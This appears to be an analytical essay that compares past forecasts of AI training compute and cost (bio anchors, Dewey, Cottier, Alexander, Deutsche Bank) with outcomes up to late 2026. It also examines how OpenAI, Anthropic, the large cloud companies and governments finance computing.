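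Measured against 2.5, better methods explain a little over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and spending explains most of the rest. Cotra's forecast of spending in 2025 was about right, but she expected growth to slow sharply after that, and there is no sign of a slowdown yet.

The effect on the date is large. Starting from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, effective compute would reach each anchor's median in these years:

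| Anchor | At 2.5 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2032 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2042 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2034 |

The short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000 in computing, but at the faster growth rate they are only five years apart. Changing the growth rate moves the medium horizon by 17 years. So as long as growth stays fast, assumptions about the brain affect the date less than they affect the cost. But growth can't stay this fast for long. By about 2032 the largest run would cost more than 1% of American GDP, so the last date in the table is probably too early.

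Reruns of Davidson's model with newer data also point to about 2030. *Takeoff Speeds Update* uses 12-fold annual growth and gives 2030 as the mean date for automating the whole economy, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. These are still forecasts, and Cotra's median of 2052 could still prove right if progress stalls, even though her growth rates were wrong.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, noticed a related problem in 2022. Cotra gave the computing requirement a wide range but entered single values for the price trend and the rate at which methods improve. That made the model overconfident, and it may be why the probability of a date before 2030 was only 8%.

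Forecasters have continued to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra published predictions for the year. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. A few months later, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The new results made her doubt that prediction, though she found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely.

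### Does biology constrain the answer at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computing so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one by measuring the other. In his view, how much computing AI needs depends on what its designers know, which nobody can work out by studying a brain or a worm. He also expected new methods that no smooth trend in efficiency would capture.

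Alexander quotes one of Yudkowsky's challenges in a 2022 review, *Bio Anchors*. At roughly Cotra's rate of improvement, ten years of better methods reduce the computing needed by a factor of 8 to 16. The methods of 2006 should therefore be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program from a decade later. In 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training deep networks, and hardly anyone would expect the attempt to succeed. This suggests that a missing idea can matter far more than a steady rate implies.

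DeepMind found with Chinchilla that a smaller model trained on more data does better for the same amount of computing. In Cotra's own update, this result made transformative AI look more expensive, because she had based the size of the network on the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data. Several readers objected that discovering a cheaper way to train can't reasonably push back the date of transformative AI. They seem right, unless there is a strong reason to think that AI must be as large as a brain.

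Defenders of the anchors claim only that they give a rough upper limit on cost, because training one giant model with existing methods is a brute-force approach, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, also drew conclusions that need fewer assumptions. He wrote on his blog Cold Takes that models would reach the size of a brain within a decade or so, and that if Cotra's projected trends held, even some very demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century.

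Alexander adds that the strange anchors hardly affect the result. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, finds this unconvincing. It compares the estimate to an economic forecast that includes a chance of the Second Coming and a chance of alien visitors. Even if the two cancelled out, a finance minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The reply sees counting the computation of worms as a sign that the estimate's author didn't know which quantities mattered.

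The two sides also disagree about whether a new method has arrived. Alexander thinks that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computing and steadily better methods, as Cotra expected. The reply cites reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer after they are asked a question. GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with a much smaller increase in training compute than earlier generations had needed. One commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace training for long, but the falling price of answers has weakened that argument.

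So far the evidence supports Cotra's accounting more than her anchors. Effective compute has tracked progress fairly well. But Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the lifetime anchor, and it didn't produce transformative AI. Nobody has tested the larger anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has praised Cotra's model, kept its structure but replaced the biological figures with his own estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from his group, the AI Futures Project, reports that his median date for automating the work of programmers at an AI company moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

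The argument mattered in practice because Open Philanthropy was a major funder of work on AI risk. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* blames late forecasts like Cotra's for years of misdirected grants. Cotra wrote in 2022 that moving her forecast earlier didn't change how much the organisation could spend on AI risk, because its capacity to find and evaluate projects was the limit.

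### Dewey's range for future runs

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (Dewey, 2021) uses much of Cotra's data but is only about ten pages long. Dewey asked how large training runs could become over the next 20 to 50 years, and whether runs of that size could match the brain.

Dewey considered budgets of $1 billion, the scale of a large physics or space project, and $100 billion, the scale of a national effort like the Manhattan Project. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. If that amount grew between 100-fold and a millionfold, a dollar would buy 10^19 to 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying the budget by the FLOP per dollar gives 10^28 FLOP at the low end and 10^34 at the high end.

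Dewey then estimated how large a model would have to be to do anything a brain can do in one second. Carlsmith's range for a second of brain activity is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP, which at about 10 FLOP per parameter gives 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. Dewey doubled these parameter counts, because a model trained with as little compute as possible has to be larger than one trained until it stops improving. He thought it a reasonable bet that a system could chain one-second steps into longer reasoning, which is roughly what reasoning models now do.

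These sizes were meant as upper limits, and Dewey concluded there was a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the tasks that are hardest to train. By 2022 he considered the analysis out of date because it came before Chinchilla. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With those figures, training Dewey's brain-sized models would take between 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount used to train Grok 4, and 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

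Training runs have grown faster than Dewey's range implied. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they will reach 10^28 FLOP in 2027, 14 years before his period begins. Hardware has improved at about the pace of his faster trend, so the gap is mainly due to budgets growing sooner than he allowed for. Dewey also assumed that methods would not improve for 20 to 50 years, which he knew was pessimistic.

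### When would a single run outgrow the economy?

OpenAI's 2018 trend could not have lasted. If the largest run of 2018 used $5 million of hardware, computing grew tenfold a year, and hardware improved by 40% a year, the cost would grow about sevenfold a year and pass American GDP in 2026. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this kind of argument in *AI and Compute* (2022) and expected growth in spending to slow considerably during the 2020s.

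Growth did slow, to between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, but that was still enough to raise the cost of the largest run from a few million dollars to about half a billion by 2025.

In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP. Costs across 124 systems had grown 3.1-fold a year. The most expensive run in the data was Minerva, a Google model for solving mathematics problems, at $3.27 million. Extending the trend from Minerva puts a $233 billion run in 2032.

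Cottier didn't trust the simple extrapolation, and his best guess was 2040, with a 90% confidence interval of 2033 to 2062. He started from $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of only 1.6-fold a year. The costs of the 25 largest systems, which had grown at about that pace since 2015, partly supported the slower rate. He acknowledged that a few unusually expensive early systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, made that trend look flatter.

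The starting point was good, since Grok 4 cost $490 million or somewhat more, but the growth rate has been much too low. Starting from Grok 4's cost, growth of 2.4 to 3.5 times a year would reach $233 billion between 2030 and 2032, so the extrapolation Cottier distrusted has so far been more accurate than his best guess. The trend for the largest systems was the least accurate, since it implied a cost of about $80 million at the start of 2030, and Grok 4 had cost six times that by 2025.

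The data also missed GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained but not yet released when Cottier's study came out in January 2023. GPT-4's amortised cost was about 12 times that of Minerva. A forecast that starts from the most expensive published run can therefore already be out of date when it comes out.

### Did GPT-6 cost $75 billion?

In early 2024 Alexander made a much simpler forecast on Astral Codex Ten. GPT-2 had cost about $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million. For GPT-5 he used a guess of $2.5 billion, which he called extremely unreliable. By these figures, each model cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before. He took 30 times as typical, which gave $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. He scaled up GPT-4's electricity use in the same way and estimated that GPT-6 would need 10 gigawatts for six months.

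OpenAI announced a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026), OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI hasn't published the cost, but the number of chips gives a rough estimate. At $3–4 million per 72-chip cabinet, the chips and their servers would cost $4–6 billion to buy, or $7–10 billion with the network and the building. Renting 100,000 chips for six months at September's price of $6.75 per chip per hour would cost about $3 billion.

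The length of the run is a guess, and "more than 100,000" could mean many more. But even twice as many chips for the same six months would cost $6 billion, less than a tenth of Alexander's figure.

Alexander had warned that OpenAI might use the name for a model that wasn't a full generation ahead, and said his numbers were for full-generation advances. Two 30-fold increases from GPT-4 would take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. In six months, 100,000 of these chips at 35% utilisation could do only about 1.4 × 10^27, a fourteenth as much. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, the run he had in mind would cost about $20 billion.

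His mistake was to assume that OpenAI would keep multiplying its training budget by 30. It found cheaper ways to improve its models, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the names advanced faster than the cost. (Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, responded to the model by declaring that human-level AI had arrived, but the strongest models still fall short of that.)

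### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

The largest recent estimate, about $900 billion for hardware, comes from an October 2026 Deutsche Bank report by the analyst Adrian Cox. Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代* (2026) describes the calculation. The bank assumed that training a human-level model takes 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. Finishing within four months would require 26 gigawatts of power and about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell.

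These numbers are consistent with each other. Each chip would have to sustain 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 35% of the peak Nvidia gives for training in 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the peak is half as high, so the same run would need twice as many chips. The cost is $115,000 per chip and $35 billion per gigawatt, close to Foxconn's estimate for the same generation.

The $900 billion is the cost of buying the hardware, so calling it the price of a training run is misleading. The bank expected the hardware for such a run to cost about $200 billion by 2030 if current trends continued, and put the cost of a single run at $20 billion. A run would therefore use up a tenth of the hardware's value, which is consistent with a four-month run on hardware that lasts a little over three years. At the same ratio, a run on today's hardware would cost about $90 billion.

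The dollar figures all depend on the bank's assumption of 10^30 FLOP. After six years of threefold annual efficiency gains, that corresponds to about 7 × 10^32 FLOP at 2020 methods, which lies between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. If the true requirement is ten times higher, every dollar figure is too. The bank didn't predict that anyone would build such a model. According to 华尔街见闻, its base case was that AI remains economically important without a breakthrough to superintelligence.

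### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Input behind the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: largest run is 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | none |
| Cotra, 2020: methods improve about fourfold from 2020 to 2025 | about 240-fold | a slow rate taken from image recognition, then slowed further |
| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI, median 2052 | undecided; reruns of a later model give about 2030 | better methods and, after 2025, spending |
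| Dewey, 2021: runs of 10^28 FLOP or more in 20 to 50 years | on course for 2027 | budgets |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022: growth in spending slows | it slowed to 2.4–3.5 times a year | none |
| Cottier, 2023: a $233 billion run in 2040 | on course for 2030–2032 | growth in spending |
| Alexander, 2024: GPT-6 costs $75 billion or more | probably $3–6 billion | a 30-fold increase per generation |
| Deutsche Bank, 2026: $200 billion of hardware for a 10^30 FLOP run by 2030 | too early to tell | |

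## Which organisations could afford it?

The 2018 comment gives four prices: $400 million for one cluster, $4 billion a year for a decade, $40 billion for a thousand attempts after prices fall, and $400 billion for a thousand attempts at once. The commenter thought large IT companies could afford the first two, startups couldn't afford even the first, and the last was unrealistic for anyone. The table lists these prices alongside real budgets, in order of size.

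| Amount | Who | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $35 million, once | University of Texas at Austin | 600 H100s with servers and network (estimated) |
| $141 million a year | MiniMax | R&D compute |
| $216 million a year | Z.ai | R&D compute |
| $400 million, once | 2018 estimate | one cluster |
| $430 million a year | US task force, 2023 | proposed shared computing for researchers |
| $1 billion, once | Japan | the Fugaku supercomputer |
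| $4 billion a year | 2018 estimate | a thousand attempts over ten years |
| $4.1 billion a year | Anthropic, 2025 | R&D compute |
| over $20 billion, once | European Commission, 2025 | fund for large AI computing sites |
| $40 billion, in total | 2018 estimate | a thousand attempts at year-ten prices |
| $40 billion a year | Anthropic, at the rate of late 2026 | all computing, including serving customers |
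| $50 billion a year | OpenAI, 2026 | all computing, including serving customers |
| $220 billion a year | Amazon, 2026 | all capital investment, including warehouses |
| $400 billion, once | 2018 estimate | a thousand clusters |
| $770 billion a year | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, 2026 | all capital investment |

OpenAI's $50 billion is a commitment for 2026 and about triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI spends the price of the commenter's cluster every three days. The five companies in the last row together invest $400 billion in about six months, though no single company invests that much in a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put their investment at $156 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter, the four companies other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion, as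 Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*.

The prices the commenter used have also fallen. At 2025 hardware prices, a thousand cluster-years cost about $8 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Even buying a thousand clusters at once, at $35 million each, would cost $35 billion. OpenAI's budget for a year could now cover what the commenter called unrealistic.

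Universities are much further behind. When the University of Texas announced its cluster of 600 H100s in January 2024, the cluster was among the largest in academia. Its peak speed is about 0.6 exaFLOP/s, more than half of what the commenter assumed for a brain. At 35% utilisation, one of the commenter's attempts would occupy the whole cluster for nearly five years.

### How much of the money pays for training?

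Most of the large totals include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and serving customers. If the same is true in 2026, it will spend about $25 billion on R&D. If final training runs take a tenth of that, as they did in 2024, they will cost $2.5 billion, slightly less than the $3–6 billion estimated for GPT-6 Astra alone. OpenAI may therefore be spending a larger share on final runs than it used to, or the estimate may be too high.

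Anthropic devotes more of its computing to R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026, down from about 40% in 2025. R&D has therefore kept its share or even gained, although revenue grew much faster than spending on computing.

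The cloud companies' totals are the least informative about training, because much of the hardware is meant to be rented to other businesses. Google, for instance, has said that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud division.

### Could a startup pay?

The commenter was wrong to rule out every startup. Anthropic, founded in 2021, spent an estimated $433 million on computing in 2023, slightly more than the commenter's cluster would have cost. Few other startups could have raised that much.

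The money came first from investors. SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, at a valuation of $852 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion over its lifetime and had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. Anthropic has therefore used up only about $10 billion of investors' money, net, because customers now pay for most of its computing.

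Some of the investors also sell computing. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon's investment would cover at most a third of that, and $20 billion of it depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones, so Anthropic would need a lot of revenue from customers to meet its commitment.

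### How renting replaces a purchase

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so they don't need the full purchase price before they start. If the owner of the commenter's $400 million cluster leased it out for five years and wanted an 8.5% return, the tenant would pay about $100 million a year. A startup could begin with a quarter of the purchase price and hope that its first model would attract enough customers or investors to pay the remaining rent.

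Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works on a much larger scale. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Other companies had borrowed the money and were relying on Anthropic's future payments to repay it.

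The largest loan, of $34.5 billion, is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company that exists only for this deal borrows from investors, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic's payments cleared the whole debt in equal yearly amounts, at an average interest rate of about 6%, it would pay roughly $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in all, without needing $34.5 billion upfront.

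Lenders would normally hesitate to depend on a company as young as Anthropic for so long. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs and profits when more of them sell, therefore guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. It must then pay whatever the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

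The remaining $4.5 billion is not guaranteed, and its lenders are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, which is $24 billion. The order of repayment explains some of this difference, so Broadcom's guarantee lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

The buildings have separate loans. Five projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct datacentres with 1.43 GW of capacity for IT equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will bear part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay. The loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the estimate from Epoch AI's cost model for a facility without its computers, so they probably cover most of the construction cost.

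Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading developers' growth. Anthropic is a fairly good test of that conclusion, because lenders agreed to much of this financing before its revenue jumped to $47 billion a year in May 2026. But only 13% of the TPU debt has no guarantee from Broadcom. A slump in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic, Broadcom and the resale value of the machines together, just when lenders would need the guarantee. Broadcom and its partners also want to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the machines alone would cost nearly $700 billion, and a company that can credibly guarantee $29 billion may not be able to guarantee 20 times as much.

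### What long contracts risk

A lease lowers the upfront cost, but the tenant has to keep paying even if its customers leave. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Spread evenly over two decades, these would come to about $45 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic spends on computing now. The actual payments may well be uneven.

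Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, about a sixth of these commitments. The rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Buying too much leaves them paying for idle machines, while buying too little drives customers away. Anthropic had too little in early 2026, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes usage limits and outages that pushed some business customers to competitors. Amodei thought losing customers for a while was better than going bankrupt by overestimating demand.

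Short contracts avoid some of this risk, but they cost more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half of its total. It told investors that this computing cost "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts and was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. It had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

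A developer that signs a long contract therefore gets a lower price but is betting on its own growth. The 2018 estimate did not include this bet, because the commenter's company paid $4 billion every year. An established company could pay that from its profits, but a startup has to convince lenders that customers will come, and the cost of convincing them is part of the price of the cluster.

### Can the largest companies keep paying?

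The cloud companies must buy hardware before they can rent it out, and this is using up their spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before investment. Since early 2023, investment had grown by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, investment would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

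The crossing may have happened slightly sooner, in the second quarter (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), which is within the range Epoch AI got by fitting the trend to different periods. Amazon's free cash flow (what remains of operating cash flow after capital investment) had already fallen to $1.2 billion for the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). Its operating cash flow rose 30% over the same period.

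If Epoch AI's trends continued, free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 for Alphabet, the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and the third quarter of 2028 for Microsoft. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, found that Alphabet and Meta already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon and SpaceX. A single quarter can be misleading, because cash flow varies with the season.

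These companies are still very profitable. They pay for a server at once but deduct its cost from profit over several years, so they can report a large profit in a year when they spend more cash than they take in. Microsoft made nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, and its operations generated almost $183 billion in cash, enough to pay for the commenter's $40 billion programme four times over.

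However, they can't keep increasing their investment this fast without outside money. If both trends continued, investment would be 38% higher than operating cash flow one year after overtaking it, and about 90% higher after two years. Some companies have already started raising money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Investors may not always be so willing. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

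This affects developers directly, since the rent they pay cloud companies depends on what it costs those companies to raise money. The effect is negligible for a single $4 billion-a-year programme but large for a run that costs hundreds of billions, because no company could pay for such a run from its own cash flow.

### National projects

Governments have paid for projects of this size before. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about 1% of American GDP each per year for a few years. It also gives their yearly budgets, scaled to the 2020 economy, as about $60 billion and $140 billion. Those amounts are closer to 0.3% and 0.7% of GDP, so "about 1%" is a generous rounding. Scaled to the 2026 economy, the budgets would be roughly $90 billion and $210 billion.

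OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is more than half the size of the Manhattan Project on this scale, and Amazon's capital investment is about the size of Apollo. Worldwide investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But many companies share that total, and most of them expect to earn the money back from customers, which nobody expected of Apollo.

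Governments spend much less on computing for AI. In January 2023 an American government task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to give researchers shared access to computing and data. OpenAI now spends that much on computing in under three weeks. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A cluster of that size cost an estimated $7–10 billion when OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, so the fund would buy two or three unless private companies added their own money.

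Governments could afford far more if they chose to. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, so the commenter's $4 billion a year would be 0.4% of its defence budget, and $40 billion would be 4%. Four billion dollars is only about four times the annual cost of running the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A medium-sized country could pay its share without a wartime effort. The $400 billion option would be harder to afford because it equals nearly two years of Apollo spending and would all be due on the first day.

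### Paying to be first and paying to follow

All four of the commenter's prices are for the first human-level system. A company that only wants to repeat an existing result can wait while better chips and methods cut the price by about three quarters each year. If the first developer paid $4 billion, a follower might pay $1 billion a year later and $250 million after two years. The last figure is a little more than Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year. Followers may also need fewer experiments.

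Companies that follow the leading AI developers still need outside money. In the accounts that Epoch AI collected, MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $53 million, little more than a third of what it spent on R&D compute. Z.ai's revenue for the first half of the year was $27 million, about a seventh of its spending on R&D compute. Serving customers was a minor expense for both, at $38 million for MiniMax and $9 million for Z.ai. Neither could have paid for its research from sales, which helps explain why both sold shares to the public in January 2026.

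Staying close behind the leaders may cost much more than following at a distance. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Yet ByteDance, which owns TikTok, borrowed $30 billion in September 2026 as its investment in AI grew, The Information reported. The loan is about 140 times what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year, though ByteDance can use its hardware for much besides training.

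### Will a few companies control development?

The rising cost of being first suggests that a few companies will do most of the development. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI could use computing equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide their hardware. MiniMax's yearly R&D compute budget would be enough to rent about 8,000 H100s throughout the year at $2 an hour each, little more than 1% of xAI's total.

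OpenAI and Anthropic may extend their lead. They used 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and their supply has been growing faster than the total. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI offered this as an illustration, not a forecast. In one sign of their growing share, xAI has agreed to rent the first Colossus site and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, though it built Colossus to compete with these companies.

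If the two companies kept growing at that pace, they would eventually be using all the world's chips and could then grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their computing power every year would then require investment in AI to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

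There is also good evidence that development is spreading. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing in 2025, which left plenty for others. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. A university that could never pay for a leading training run can therefore use a model nearly as good, if it has the hardware to run it. The leading developers also face competition. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

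Open models spread the use of AI more than its development. Somebody still has to pay to train them, and a company can stop releasing its models at any time. Five organisations with similar amounts of computing are far from a monopoly, even if nobody else can join them. On the evidence so far, high costs have limited how many companies can be first to a new level of ability, but they haven't stopped others from reaching it within months.

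The value of those months depends on what the leaders do with them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use its models to develop their successors faster, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. If the plan works, a four-month delay could leave followers much further behind in ability than it does today, and cheaper copying would no longer be enough to catch up. Epoch AI found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, but a change that small could easily have other causes.
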